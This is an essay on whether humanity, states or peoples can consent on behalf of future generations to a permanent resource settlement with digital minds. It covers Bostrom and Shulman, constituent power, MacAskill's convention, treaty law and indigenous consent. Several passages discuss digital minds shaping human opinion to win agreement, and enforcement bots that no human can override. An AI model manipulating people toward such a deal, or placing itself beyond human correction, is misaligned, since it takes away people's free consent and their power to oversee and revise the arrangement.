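# Who can consent for humanity and for future generations to a lasting settlement with digital minds

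## What a settlement with digital minds would be, and what consent to it requires

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Some digital minds may have moral status, meaning that what happens to them would matter for their own sake, as it does for people. Whether any existing AI system has moral status is an open question. If such minds come to exist in large numbers, humans will have to share resources and political power with them. One way to set the terms would be a settlement, a lasting agreement on who gets which resources, who has which rights and who governs what.

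A settlement with digital minds would cover everyone alive and, if it lasted, everyone born afterwards. An agreement ordinarily binds only the people who made it, so it is unclear who, if anyone, could accept one for all of humanity. Political philosophers have long asked a similar question about governments, which rule many people who never agreed to them. Digital minds would also be a new kind of party to an agreement, possibly much faster and more persuasive than the humans negotiating with them.

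### Why anyone would want a settlement

The case for seeking terms comes largely from Shulman and Bostrom, two researchers who worked together at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they point out that software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow as fast as factories could supply the hardware, while humans need nine months to produce one baby. Digital minds would probably also need less energy. In their example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so have far more experience in each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

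This would cause trouble even if nobody were a utilitarian. If a state pays every citizen the same basic income and digital minds count as citizens, the payment falls as they multiply, until a human can no longer live on it. If every citizen has one vote, the digital minds soon hold an enormous majority, which gives them control over taxes and property law.

The income example is weaker than it looks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that many states pay disability benefits without anyone thinking this unfair to people without disabilities, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. The voting example has no similarly easy solution.

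Digital minds would also have good reason to fear humans, who will hold most of the power at the start and could create, copy and delete them at will. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) want to avoid anything like factory farming of these minds. They also give a reason to want lasting terms. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate but on a digital timescale, people would face more upheavals in one lifetime than they could plausibly survive.

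### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for sharing out the world's resources:

- Policy A gives humans everything.
- Policy B gives super-beneficiaries everything.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and leaves humans the other 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who adds up all well-being and prefers the larger sum, would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom say C may be more than 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would be an enormous fortune. Each side therefore gives up little to avoid risking everything. If A and B were equally likely and B left humans with nothing, a human who took the gamble could expect half the value of A, while C would provide over 90% for certain. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral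 error and respects the fact that people hold different moral views.

The argument for the 90% figure is thin, a criticism also made in the forum post. The idea is presumably that extra resources matter little once everyone is very well off, but the figure depends on how quickly their benefit shrinks. Economists often assume that value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Moving from A to C loses four tenfold steps. For that loss to be less than a tenth of the total value, the resources in A would have to be more than forty tenfold steps above the level at which resources are worth nothing to people. If instead the benefit levels off once people have health, long life and plenty, 90% is easy to reach. According to the forum post, Bostrom had earlier suspected that rich future humans might find expensive new ways to live better, which would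 count against levelling off.

The 0.01% figure is also only one of several possible shares. Bostrom and Shulman's later paper lists possible minimums, with a weaker case for each larger one. Everyone should get at least a fantastically good life, each person should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008%, about a twelfth of what humans get under C. Ten percent is a thousand times what they get under C. Two people who both favour compromise can therefore differ more than ten-thousandfold on humanity's share, so agreeing to compromise leaves most of the bargaining still to do.

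### An example to work with

In a hypothetical settlement, humans govern themselves on Earth and keep a fixed 0.01% of all the resources that either side can ever reach. Digital minds get the rest. AI systems that Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots enforce the terms on both sides, and the agreement has no end date.

This is an illustration, not a forecast or a proposal. The split is policy C, and the enforcers are there to stop one side from trampling the other after the deal, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as the harder part of the problem. The example adds self-rule on Earth because wealth is worth less to people who have no say over the laws that protect it. Someone born under this settlement five hundred years from now would probably be far richer than anyone alive today, but she would have no way to get a larger share, whatever she thought of the bargain.

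### What makes consent valid

The most detailed work on consent comes from medical ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when the person giving it is capable of deciding, has enough information and acts voluntarily. Patients decide about their own bodies, so doctors seldom need to ask whether a patient has the authority to decide. Consent to a settlement also requires that whoever gives it has that authority, and this fourth condition is the hardest to meet.

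Capacity may be a harder requirement to meet than it looks. Most adults can decide about an operation, but bioethicists commonly hold that the capacity a person needs depends on what she is consenting to, and it is reasonable to doubt that many people can think well about dividing up galaxies forever. Children and adults who lack capacity would need proxies, including infants, who would live under the settlement longest and have the least say in accepting it.

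Courts and ethicists have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. No profession has customs for settlements with digital minds, so only the other two can apply. A reasonable person would want to know how large the total is likely to be, and whether the enforcers do what their makers say they do. Much of this will be unknown. That may not invalidate consent, since ethicists generally accept that volunteers in an early drug trial can give informed consent before anyone has discovered the side effects. But if digital minds hid something important, or explained it in terms no human could follow, the consent would fail for the same reason it fails when a doctor gives a grim prognosis in obscure Latin.

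Whether consent is voluntary depends on what humans could otherwise expect. Philosophers usually define coercion as threatening a person with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against either what she has now or what she ought to have. "Accept 0.01% or we take everything" is coercion if humans are entitled to anything. If nobody threatens anyone, and humans simply expect to lose ground every year without a deal, their consent may still be valid. The encyclopedia's example suggests this, since a rich patient who must choose between death and a drug with horrible side effects can still consent to the drug. On one proposal, consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options, so it matters why the alternatives are bad, and whether the digital minds made them bad in order to get a yes. Some ethicists still think that having no decent choice weakens consent. Power can also cast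 doubt on consent when nobody makes a threat. A patient might join her own doctor's study because she fears that her care will suffer if she refuses. Even if the doctor never hinted at this, many people regard her consent as suspect because the doctor has so much power over her. Humans who relied on digital minds for food and medicine would be in a similar position.

Consent requires authority over what is being given up. The philosopher A. John Simmons defined consent in 1976 as granting somebody else a right over matters in which "only the consenter is normally free to act" (quoted in the notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*). A voter can therefore give up her own claim to a distant star but not her neighbour's, and it isn't clear that she has a claim to give up. Bostrom and Shulman observe that nearly all future resources lie in outer space, where existing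 property arrangements offer no stable framework. If humans don't own the galaxies, leaving 99.99% of them to digital minds is more like promising not to compete for them than selling them.

There are some things no one can sign away. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and notes that most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave. Citizens of a democracy let representatives decide much for them, but they cannot waive the right to vote altogether. The example settlement does not go that far, since it leaves humans self-rule on Earth, but it does remove their power to revise the settlement alone. Patients can usually withdraw consent to invasive treatment at any time, whereas someone who sells a car cannot take it back after signing. A settlement without an exit resembles the car sale, except that it also binds people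 who did not agree to it.

### One person's consent, a group's consent, and legitimacy

Individual consent is consent that people give for themselves. If the settlement required it, some eight billion people would each have to agree to the terms, and anyone who refused would not be covered by them. Governments rarely work this way. According to the encyclopedia, they affect accident rates on a grand scale when they change traffic rules, yet hardly anyone thinks every citizen must agree first.

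Collective decisions rely instead on corporate consent, which a body or procedure gives on behalf of a group it is authorized to decide for, including the members who disagree. A trade union's vote on a pay deal is an example. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, a paper on when outsiders may defend a group from attack against the wishes of some of its members, starts from the difficulty that a group cannot straightforwardly consent or refuse as a single person can. Corporate consent needs a rule for turning many answers into one. Somebody must have had the authority to adopt that rule, and a member who rejects the rule will not be persuaded by its result.

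Legitimacy is the right of a decision or a government to be accepted as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes it from effective power, since a regime can get people to obey without having the right to rule them. Consent is one possible source of that right, and philosophers have proposed others. On the instrumentalist theory, which the encyclopedia also covers, an authority is more legitimate the better it gets people to carry out duties they already have. An instrumentalist could therefore call the settlement binding without any vote, provided it made humans and digital minds treat each other as they should. Simmons, by contrast, holds that political authority can be morally justified and still not legitimate. Someone who shares this view could call the settlement wise and generous and still deny that it binds a person who never agreed to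 it.

Hypothetical consent lies between these positions. It is the idea that what people would accept under suitable conditions can count even when nobody has asked them. Cynthia Stark argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) that hypothetical consent can make a political order legitimate but cannot create an obligation to obey it. If she is right, an argument that any sensible person would accept 0.01% could help to justify setting up the enforcers, but it would not show that a dissenter had a duty to go along.

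### Three difficulties

No body has authority to speak for humanity. Governments have some claim to speak for their own citizens, though some have a much stronger claim than others. Even if humanity could act as a single people with constituent power, the power to create a constitution, somebody would still have to organize the act and decide who took part.

People who do not yet exist cannot give or refuse consent. Doctors face a milder form of this problem when a patient arrives unconscious, and they treat her on the presumption that she would agree. Defenders of presumed consent in other settings, such as organ donation, rely on the fact that anyone who objects can easily opt out. Nobody born under the example settlement could opt out. A settlement will also partly shape the wishes of people born under it, whereas the doctor is guessing at wishes the patient already has.

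The remaining difficulty is that the digital minds may influence humanity's answer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that humans "might be easily persuadable by powerful AIs", or by other humans who use such AIs, and researchers have begun to test how far AI systems can change people's opinions. Even if the digital minds used no lies or threats and made only sound arguments, it would still matter that one party had produced the other's wish to accept the settlement.

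Bostrom and Shulman raise this worry about consent by AIs as well. They write that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult, because a developer could engineer a mind to agree to whatever the developer wanted, and one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. The worry also applies to one of their own ideas for keeping humans safe, which is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether it is objectionable to design a mind's preferences so that it will consent, and they compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, which many people would find disturbing. They see two differences. Whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and there may be no neutral default. It might also be possible to build a mind that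 has no hidden wishes that conflict with the designed ones. They do not claim that this settles the question.

The same doubt applies to human consent, where the defence is weaker. Humans have opinions before any digital mind tries to persuade them, so the default is what they would have concluded by arguing among themselves. That default is blurry, because parties, churches and newspapers already do so much to shape opinion. Still, a digital mind that campaigned for a yes could not argue that it had to give humans some preference or other. Bostrom and Shulman, who offer all their propositions "very tentatively", advise against making many permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse them. Human consent to terms without an end date could easily be such a choice if digital minds had worked to bring it about.

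## The view that humanity can consent as a single people

A constitution binds citizens who voted against it and citizens born long after the vote, and most people accept this. The usual explanation is that the people as a whole made the constitution. If the French and the Americans could each act as one people to found a state, perhaps humanity could do the same to establish a settlement with digital minds. On this view, humanity already holds the authority to consent, so no government needs the authority to sign for the species.

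### Constituent power

The idea took shape in France in 1789, after the king had summoned the Estates-General. In this assembly the clergy, the nobility and everyone else (the Third Estate) traditionally voted as separate orders, so the two privileged orders could outvote the rest. Sieyès argued in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789) that the commoners already had everything they needed to form "a complete nation", and that France would gain by abolishing the privileged order. He counted fewer than 200,000 clergy and nobles in a country of more than 25 million.

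Sieyès also argued that a government cannot write its own constitution, because it has only the powers that the constitution gives it. The constitution's author is the nation, which holds the constituent power. He imagined a nation forming in stages. Isolated individuals first want to unite, and wanting this is enough to give them all the rights of a nation. They then work out together what they need, and once they are too numerous to meet, they hand common affairs to representatives. To write a constitution, the nation picks special representatives for that job alone. Existing law cannot restrict them, because they stand in for the nation, which is the source of law. In June 1789 the deputies of the Third Estate proclaimed themselves a National Assembly, and according to Macmillan's *Listening to the Past*, his pamphlet did much to persuade them.

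Much of Sieyès's account of the nation would apply to humanity. There is no world government, but Sieyès held that a nation exists before its government. Eight billion people cannot meet, but they could choose delegates. They would not all have to agree, since Sieyès let the majority speak for the whole.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, reworked the theory in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). He defined constituent power as the political will that can decide what form a people's political existence takes. He thought a people could make that decision only if it was already a political unit, conscious of itself as distinct from others. It did not need a ballot, because it could consent by cheering in a crowd or by taking part in public life without objecting. This should worry anyone who wants to use the theory here, because almost any settlement could be approved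 if silence counted as consent.

In *The Concept of the Political*, Schmitt argued that humanity could not be a political unit, partly because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". Digital minds could make humanity a political unit even without being enemies, because they would give humans, for the first time, somebody to negotiate with as humans. This is probably the best reason to think that humanity could become a people although it has never been one, but it isn't conclusive. People who face the same counterpart can still want opposite things, and some humans, such as the owners of the data centres, might benefit greatly from terms that most humans hated.

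### Constituent power beyond the state

Several theorists have tried to separate constituent power from the nation, mostly with the European Union in mind. In *The Crisis of the European Union* (2012), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that each European takes part in the founding both as a future citizen of the Union and as a member of an existing nation, with an interest in keeping the state that protects her freedoms. He sketches a similar arrangement for the world, with an assembly that represents people both as world citizens and as citizens of their states. But he gives it narrow tasks, chiefly keeping the peace and protecting human rights. He leaves questions of distribution, which would be the main subject of a settlement with digital minds, to bargaining among the large powers.

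In *Constituent Power in the European Union* (2020), the political theorist Markus Patberg argues that national governments, which are themselves created by constitutions, use a power that belongs to citizens when they write and amend the Union's treaties. The same objection would apply to a settlement that diplomats negotiated and signed. It applies fairly well to the United Nations Charter, whose preamble begins with "We the peoples" and ends with their governments agreeing to the text.

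*Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, is one proposal for a worldwide constitution to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The constitution would treat AGI as a global commons and create a Governance Council, which could intervene in emergencies, and an Ethics Council to advise it. The framework also calls for humans to "parent" any sentient AI and to honour its potential rights. In the preamble, "We, as future ancestors and stewards of future generations" establish the constitution. Four people wrote the framework, and they offer it as a guide for a participatory process that has yet to happen. They also want the Governance Council to be chosen democratically, but that process could begin only after somebody had adopted the constitution that creates the council.

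*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests drafting a constitution for superintelligence that does not rest purely on human interests. If the constitution is meant to reflect the interests of other beings too, humanity's consent alone would hardly be enough.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives a reason to doubt that a text for everyone could have much authority. Anthropic, an AI company, trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects that a private company wrote these principles and meant them to apply universally. He would have the public of each jurisdiction draft the principles for every frontier model that operates there, through hearings and citizens' assemblies. He thinks authority gets its legitimacy from the shared experience of a particular political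 community. Humanity as a whole has less shared experience than any smaller group. Sieyès would answer that wanting to unite is enough, but evidence that humanity wants to is hard to find.

### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at the research organization Forethought, has a more concrete plan. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, starts from the possibility that AI will speed up technological change as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, perhaps within months or a few years. He would prepare for this "intelligence explosion" as follows:

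1. A panel of leading experts decides when the explosion has begun. Technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators guide the panel but do not bind it.
2. The United States commits in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when the panel makes that decision.
3. During the month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression such as stealing model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system.
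4. The convention drafts treaties on matters that existing law barely covers. These include who gets the resources of space, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and what rights digital beings have.

MacAskill wants the declaration to come before any country has overwhelming power, while other countries can still make credible threats. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians believe what is coming and delegates can get good advice from AI systems. He says the note is unfinished and that he does not currently plan to develop it.

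He admits that the United States would probably still make the decisions, with input from other countries. He thinks a more equal arrangement is "on the table" but much less feasible. He compares this to the United Nations, whose charter he says the United States wrote almost entirely. But according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, Britain also did much of the work, and sometimes let the Americans take the credit to keep American opinion favourable. The other great powers contributed very little. The big four had agreed the basics by October 1944, and at the San Francisco conference the next year they could veto amendments from smaller countries. The US State Department also chose which campaigning groups could attend, and left out supporters of world government. The groups it admitted won some real concessions, including a commission on human rights. But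 if a settlement with digital minds followed this model, a couple of governments would write the text and the others would be able to sign it.

MacAskill's earlier sketch, *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), is more generous to the rest of the world. "Viatopia" is his term for a society that is on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He proposes that once somebody has built human-level AI that reliably does what people intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution that covers space resources and the rights of AIs. If a month is too short, they can adopt a constitution that lasts one year and then renegotiate. They could keep extending the process for as long as they need, which MacAskill thinks might be months or thousands of years. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you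 think*, he compares his aim with that of the American Constitutional Convention, because he wants to fix a process for deliberating and experimenting and leave the outcome open.

In a comment on the 2025 post, Jacob Watts objected that a world with ever longer conventions is also one that locks itself in for longer and longer periods. MacAskill raises the same danger earlier in the post. A world government that has secured its power for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. A temporary constitution can also stay in force. West Germany's drafters meant the Basic Law of 1949 as a stopgap until reunification, but it is still Germany's constitution. That turned out well, mainly because Germans kept the power to vote out their governments. Whoever holds power during the first year of a world constitution, most likely the country that called the convention,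 will have a large say in whether there is a real renegotiation.

The 2026 version of such a convention could not claim to act for humanity. The host would set the conditions of entry and probably have the last word, whereas Sieyès's special representatives had authority only because the nation had chosen them for the task. Inviting every country, as in the 2025 version, would help, but delegates would still speak for governments, some of them unelected. Neither version gives digital minds a seat, so the delegates could write the terms that humans would offer, but there would be no settlement until digital minds had agreed to those terms or others.

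In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that including everyone matters less than it seems. They consider the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. They would rather have a coalition of democracies run it than a global democracy, though they hold this view weakly. They point out that most beings who matter morally would go unrepresented under either system, since most are future beings, and animals and digital minds would also have no vote. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They also cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, against 31% in the countries most likely to join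 the coalition.

This is a reasonable argument about diversity of moral opinion, which is what they say the orders of magnitude measure, but it doesn't work for consent. The billions of people outside the coalition would not have authorized anything, however varied the opinions inside it were. An instrumentalist about legitimacy could still defend the coalition, or MacAskill's convention, by arguing that it would govern well. That defence may be correct, but it doesn't depend on humanity having agreed.

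### The demand for public buy-in

Many more people have backed a simpler demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, released a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

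An unusual mix of people signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed several of the techniques behind current AI; Prince Harry; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Steve Bannon; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. About 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* soon afterwards, and the institute has since listed about 134,000 signatures.

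The signatories want the public to agree before anyone builds the technology, whereas MacAskill's delegates would meet when it was nearly finished. The timing matters because, if superintelligent digital minds arrived without the public's agreement, humans would be negotiating a settlement from a position they had never accepted, and it would be harder to call their consent voluntary.

But the Statement's single sentence does not specify whose buy-in counts or how much counts as strong. The institute released a poll at the same time. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reported that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. In the release, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive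 director, complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did". The sample was 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Even a perfect global poll would only measure what people think. People who answer a poll don't expect their answers to give anyone authority, which is why governments don't ratify treaties by survey.

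### The paradox of founding

Suppose somebody fixed all of these defects, so that every region elected delegates for the purpose, the delegates spent ten years on the text, and the whole world voted on it at the end. Humanity would still need rules about who may vote and how to count the votes before it could decide anything as a body. Somebody would have to set those rules first, because humanity could not approve anything, including the rules, without them.

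Sieyès defined a nation as a body of associates who live under a common law and are represented by the same legislature. By this definition, a nation already has a law and a legislature before it makes its constitution, a difficulty he did not quite admit. France in 1789 did have a king, borders and a procedure for electing deputies, but humanity has much less to start from.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had seen the problem earlier. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he observes that people must agree unanimously at least once to adopt majority voting. He adds that people need public spirit to accept good laws, but good laws are what produce public spirit. His solution is a lawgiver, an outsider who drafts the laws but has no power to impose them, and who persuades people to accept them by claiming that they come from the gods. Ideally, the lawgiver would be a superior intelligence that understood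 all human passions but felt none of them. Many people would now think of an AI system, and MacAskill does rely on AI advice for his convention. In a settlement with digital minds, however, that advice could come from the other party.

Jacques Derrida found the same circle in the American Declaration of Independence. In his 1976 lecture *Declarations of Independence*, he notes that the signatories act by the authority of "the good People of these Colonies". But before the signing there was no independent people that could have authorized them, so the signing creates the people in whose name it is done. He thinks nobody can decide whether the declaration reports an independence that already exists or brings it about, and that it works because of this ambiguity.

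The political theorist Bonnie Honig argues in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007) that the problem of forming a people doesn't end with the founding. Children are born and immigrants arrive every day, so a people is always still being made out of a crowd. She sees an advantage in this, because anyone who claims to speak for the people remains open to challenge. A settlement without an end date would remove much of that advantage. Everyone who accepted it would be dead within a century or so, and later generations could dispute the claim that they had agreed but couldn't change the settlement.

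### Can later acceptance repair a founding?

Nations exist, so the circle can't prevent their founding in practice. The most common reply is that a founding can gain its authority afterwards. Habermas made a version of this reply in *Constitutional Democracy* (2001), where he describes a constitution as a project that each generation takes up and corrects. The founders may have left out most of the population, but the excluded people later win the vote by appealing to the founders' own principles.

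Japan is a good case for this reply. Its 1947 constitution begins "We, the Japanese people", although officials of the American occupation wrote the first full draft in about a week. The Japanese then went at least 75 years without amending it. A vastly stronger party wrote the terms and the weaker one seems to have accepted them, which is roughly what an optimist would hope for from a settlement with digital minds. But the Japanese could have amended their constitution with two-thirds of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum, so the fact that they kept it is some evidence that they accepted it. If treaty bots prevent any change to a settlement, five centuries of peace would not be evidence that people accept it.

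The legal philosopher Hans Lindahl gives a subtler reply in *Constituent Power and Reflexive Identity* (2007). He argues that someone always has to speak first for a "we" without a mandate. The claim that this "we" exists becomes true, if it ever does, when people see themselves as its members and use the powers the constitution gives them. People who vote, sue the government or run for office are treating the constitution as theirs. The group's identity is reflexive in that its members refer to themselves as the group.

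This is a better test than Schmitt's, because it requires people to act. Under it, a convention with a doubtful mandate could become humanity's convention over time, if people everywhere came to use its institutions. But people often use powers under arrangements they reject. In the example settlement, humans govern themselves on Earth, and they would presumably vote and go to court there whatever they thought about losing 99.99% of the resources. This would show that they accept self-rule on Earth, but little else. Lindahl himself stresses that whoever founds a "we" also excludes some people from it, and they may never accept it.

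The favorite example of those who defend unauthorized conventions is Philadelphia in 1787. Congress had called the delegates together "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation", the agreement then in force among the thirteen states. Any change to the Articles needed the approval of Congress and of all thirteen legislatures. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, which would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states had approved it. Rhode Island had sent no delegates. James Madison defended the convention in *Federalist* No. 40. He thought it absurd that one state could decide the fate of twelve. He also argued that the delegates had only made a recommendation, which was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" until the people approved it.

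Madison's second argument would help MacAskill, because if MacAskill's convention only proposes terms, it matters less who called it. Consent would then depend entirely on ratification, where the two cases differ. Each American state already had voters, a legislature and a way of counting votes, and a state that refused could legally stay out, though it might face pressure to join. Rhode Island ratified by two votes in May 1790, days after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade. Hannah Arendt argues in *On Revolution* (1963) that the Americans escaped the vicious circle because their delegates came from towns and states that were already governing themselves. If she is right, Philadelphia shows how existing political bodies can combine into a larger one. For humanity, those bodies would be the world's states, and their consent is different from the consent of a single human people.

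Suppose the replies succeed, and humanity can become a people by acting like one. Sieyès also held that a nation cannot give up its right to will, and so can always remake its constitution. If humanity accepts a settlement through this constituent power, it keeps the power to undo the settlement and has no authority to agree to terms that machines will enforce forever. One could answer that a constitution is a nation's arrangement with itself, while a settlement is a bargain with another party, who will have relied on it. That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer base the case for humanity's consent on how nations found their constitutions.

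## The view that consent must come through states, peoples and elected governments

Governments regularly make agreements that bind citizens who oppose them and people not yet born, without first forming a new people. Humans could accept a settlement with digital minds in the same way. Each government would agree to the terms for its own population, and humanity would have consented once enough governments had agreed. Some supporters of this approach would also give a separate say to peoples who live inside states but don't control them. Others would skip the settlement and let elected governments deal with digital minds through ordinary laws, which the next government can change.

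### Consent by treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules. The party to a treaty is the state, which outlasts any particular government. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state without proving that anyone at home agrees. The state must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse not to. A new government therefore inherits its predecessors' treaties, even if it won power by promising to abandon them.

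A state can object that whoever signed a treaty broke one of the state's own rules for making treaties, but only if that rule was fundamentally important and the violation would have been obvious to other states. It can leave if the treaty provides for withdrawal or if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state usually has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances sometimes releases a state, but never from a treaty that fixes a boundary. An agreement that divided the galaxies between humans and digital minds could plausibly count as a boundary treaty.

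Cuba's experience gives some idea of what a treaty without an exit is like. Under a 1934 treaty, the United States keeps its naval base at Guantánamo Bay until both governments agree otherwise or the Americans abandon it. Since Fidel Castro's revolutionaries took power in 1959, Cuba has wanted the base back and has cashed only one of the annual rent cheques. The Cuban government argues that the original lease was made under duress, but the Convention's rule against coerced treaties applies only to treaties made after the Convention came into force.

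That rule is one of several on defective consent. A treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter, and a signature has no legal effect if somebody coerced the official who gave it. A state can treat its consent as invalid if another party used fraud or bribed its representative. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states as a whole accept as having no exceptions. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, gave examples of such norms, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, and the right of peoples to self-determination.

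These grounds are narrower than the tests for valid consent in medicine. At the conference that adopted the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. If digital minds stopped trading with any country that refused to sign a settlement, the signatures would probably still be valid.

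Treaty law does make one concession to later generations. If a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it ends. If nearly every state had come to believe by 2300 that nobody may sign away the resources of the unborn, the example settlement would legally end. But the treaty bots would go on enforcing it unless their designers had provided for this.

A more basic gap is that the Convention covers only treaties between states. It allows for binding agreements between states and other "subjects of international law", such as international organizations, but states would first have to recognize digital minds as such subjects. Until then, governments could only agree among themselves on what to offer.

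### Consent by peoples

A state's signature is poor evidence of consent from people whom the state conquered. Many indigenous peoples made their own treaties with colonial powers, and the colonial powers often broke them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognizes that these peoples have a right to self-determination, which includes governing their own internal affairs and choosing their own representatives. The General Assembly adopted it by 143 votes to 4, and the four states that voted against it (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it.

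The central standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is free, prior and informed consent. It is strictest about removing indigenous peoples from their land, which governments may not do without that consent. For new laws that may affect them, and for projects such as mines on their territory, states must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Governments tend to read this phrase as a duty to seek consent, while many indigenous organizations read it as a right to refuse. The declaration is not a treaty, and it cannot be read as authorizing the breakup of an existing state.

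The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) gives the most useful official account of what the standard requires. Consent is free only if there is no intimidation, coercion or manipulation and the people concerned have real control over how the consultation runs. It is prior only if talks begin while the proposal is still being designed and the people have enough time to decide in their own way. It is informed only if they have accurate information in a language they understand, including on how far the project can be reversed. The Expert Mechanism adds that consent is a continuing negotiation in which the people can propose a different plan, and that the right belongs to the people as a whole, so no individual member can exercise it.

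This is corporate consent, which has an advantage over the consent of humanity because the group already exists and has its own ways of deciding. It would still be hard to extend to a settlement with digital minds. The strongest provisions protect land that a people has traditionally owned or used, so they would not cover other galaxies. The provision on new laws fits better, since a settlement would certainly affect indigenous peoples. But if each of the world's several thousand indigenous peoples could refuse, there would almost certainly be no settlement, and if none of them could, they would have only a right to be consulted.

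The standard may be more useful to humanity as a whole. In a negotiation with digital minds, all humans could be in roughly the position of an indigenous people facing an industrial state, with less technology and less ability to check the other side's claims. They would want help from the first draft onwards, time to think, explanations they could follow, and a process free of manipulation. The requirement that the process be free of manipulation goes further than the Convention, whose closest rule is the one on fraud.

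The history of such agreements is discouraging, though. Under the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the Sioux could give up reservation land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. After prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, only about a tenth signed an agreement to give them up, but Congress took the hills anyway in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $105 million for the Sioux, who have refused the money because they want the land. The treaty set a demanding test of consent, but nobody who wanted it applied had the power to enforce it.

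### Ordinary democracy instead of a settlement

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often suppose that humanity will need new institutions to get through the coming changes. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that existing institutions will do better. By liberalism they mean markets that democratic governments regulate. They compare today's longtermists with Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee that elected governments would respond with the welfare state.

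Their most relevant argument is that democracies can correct mistakes. In a democracy every policy is provisional, because voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and the next government can reverse what the last one did. Losers accept defeat because they expect to have other chances to win. For this to work, voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote against whoever is in charge. Democracies can also correct their own procedures, for instance by amending the constitution or changing the voting system. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and mistakes may be easier to make permanent.

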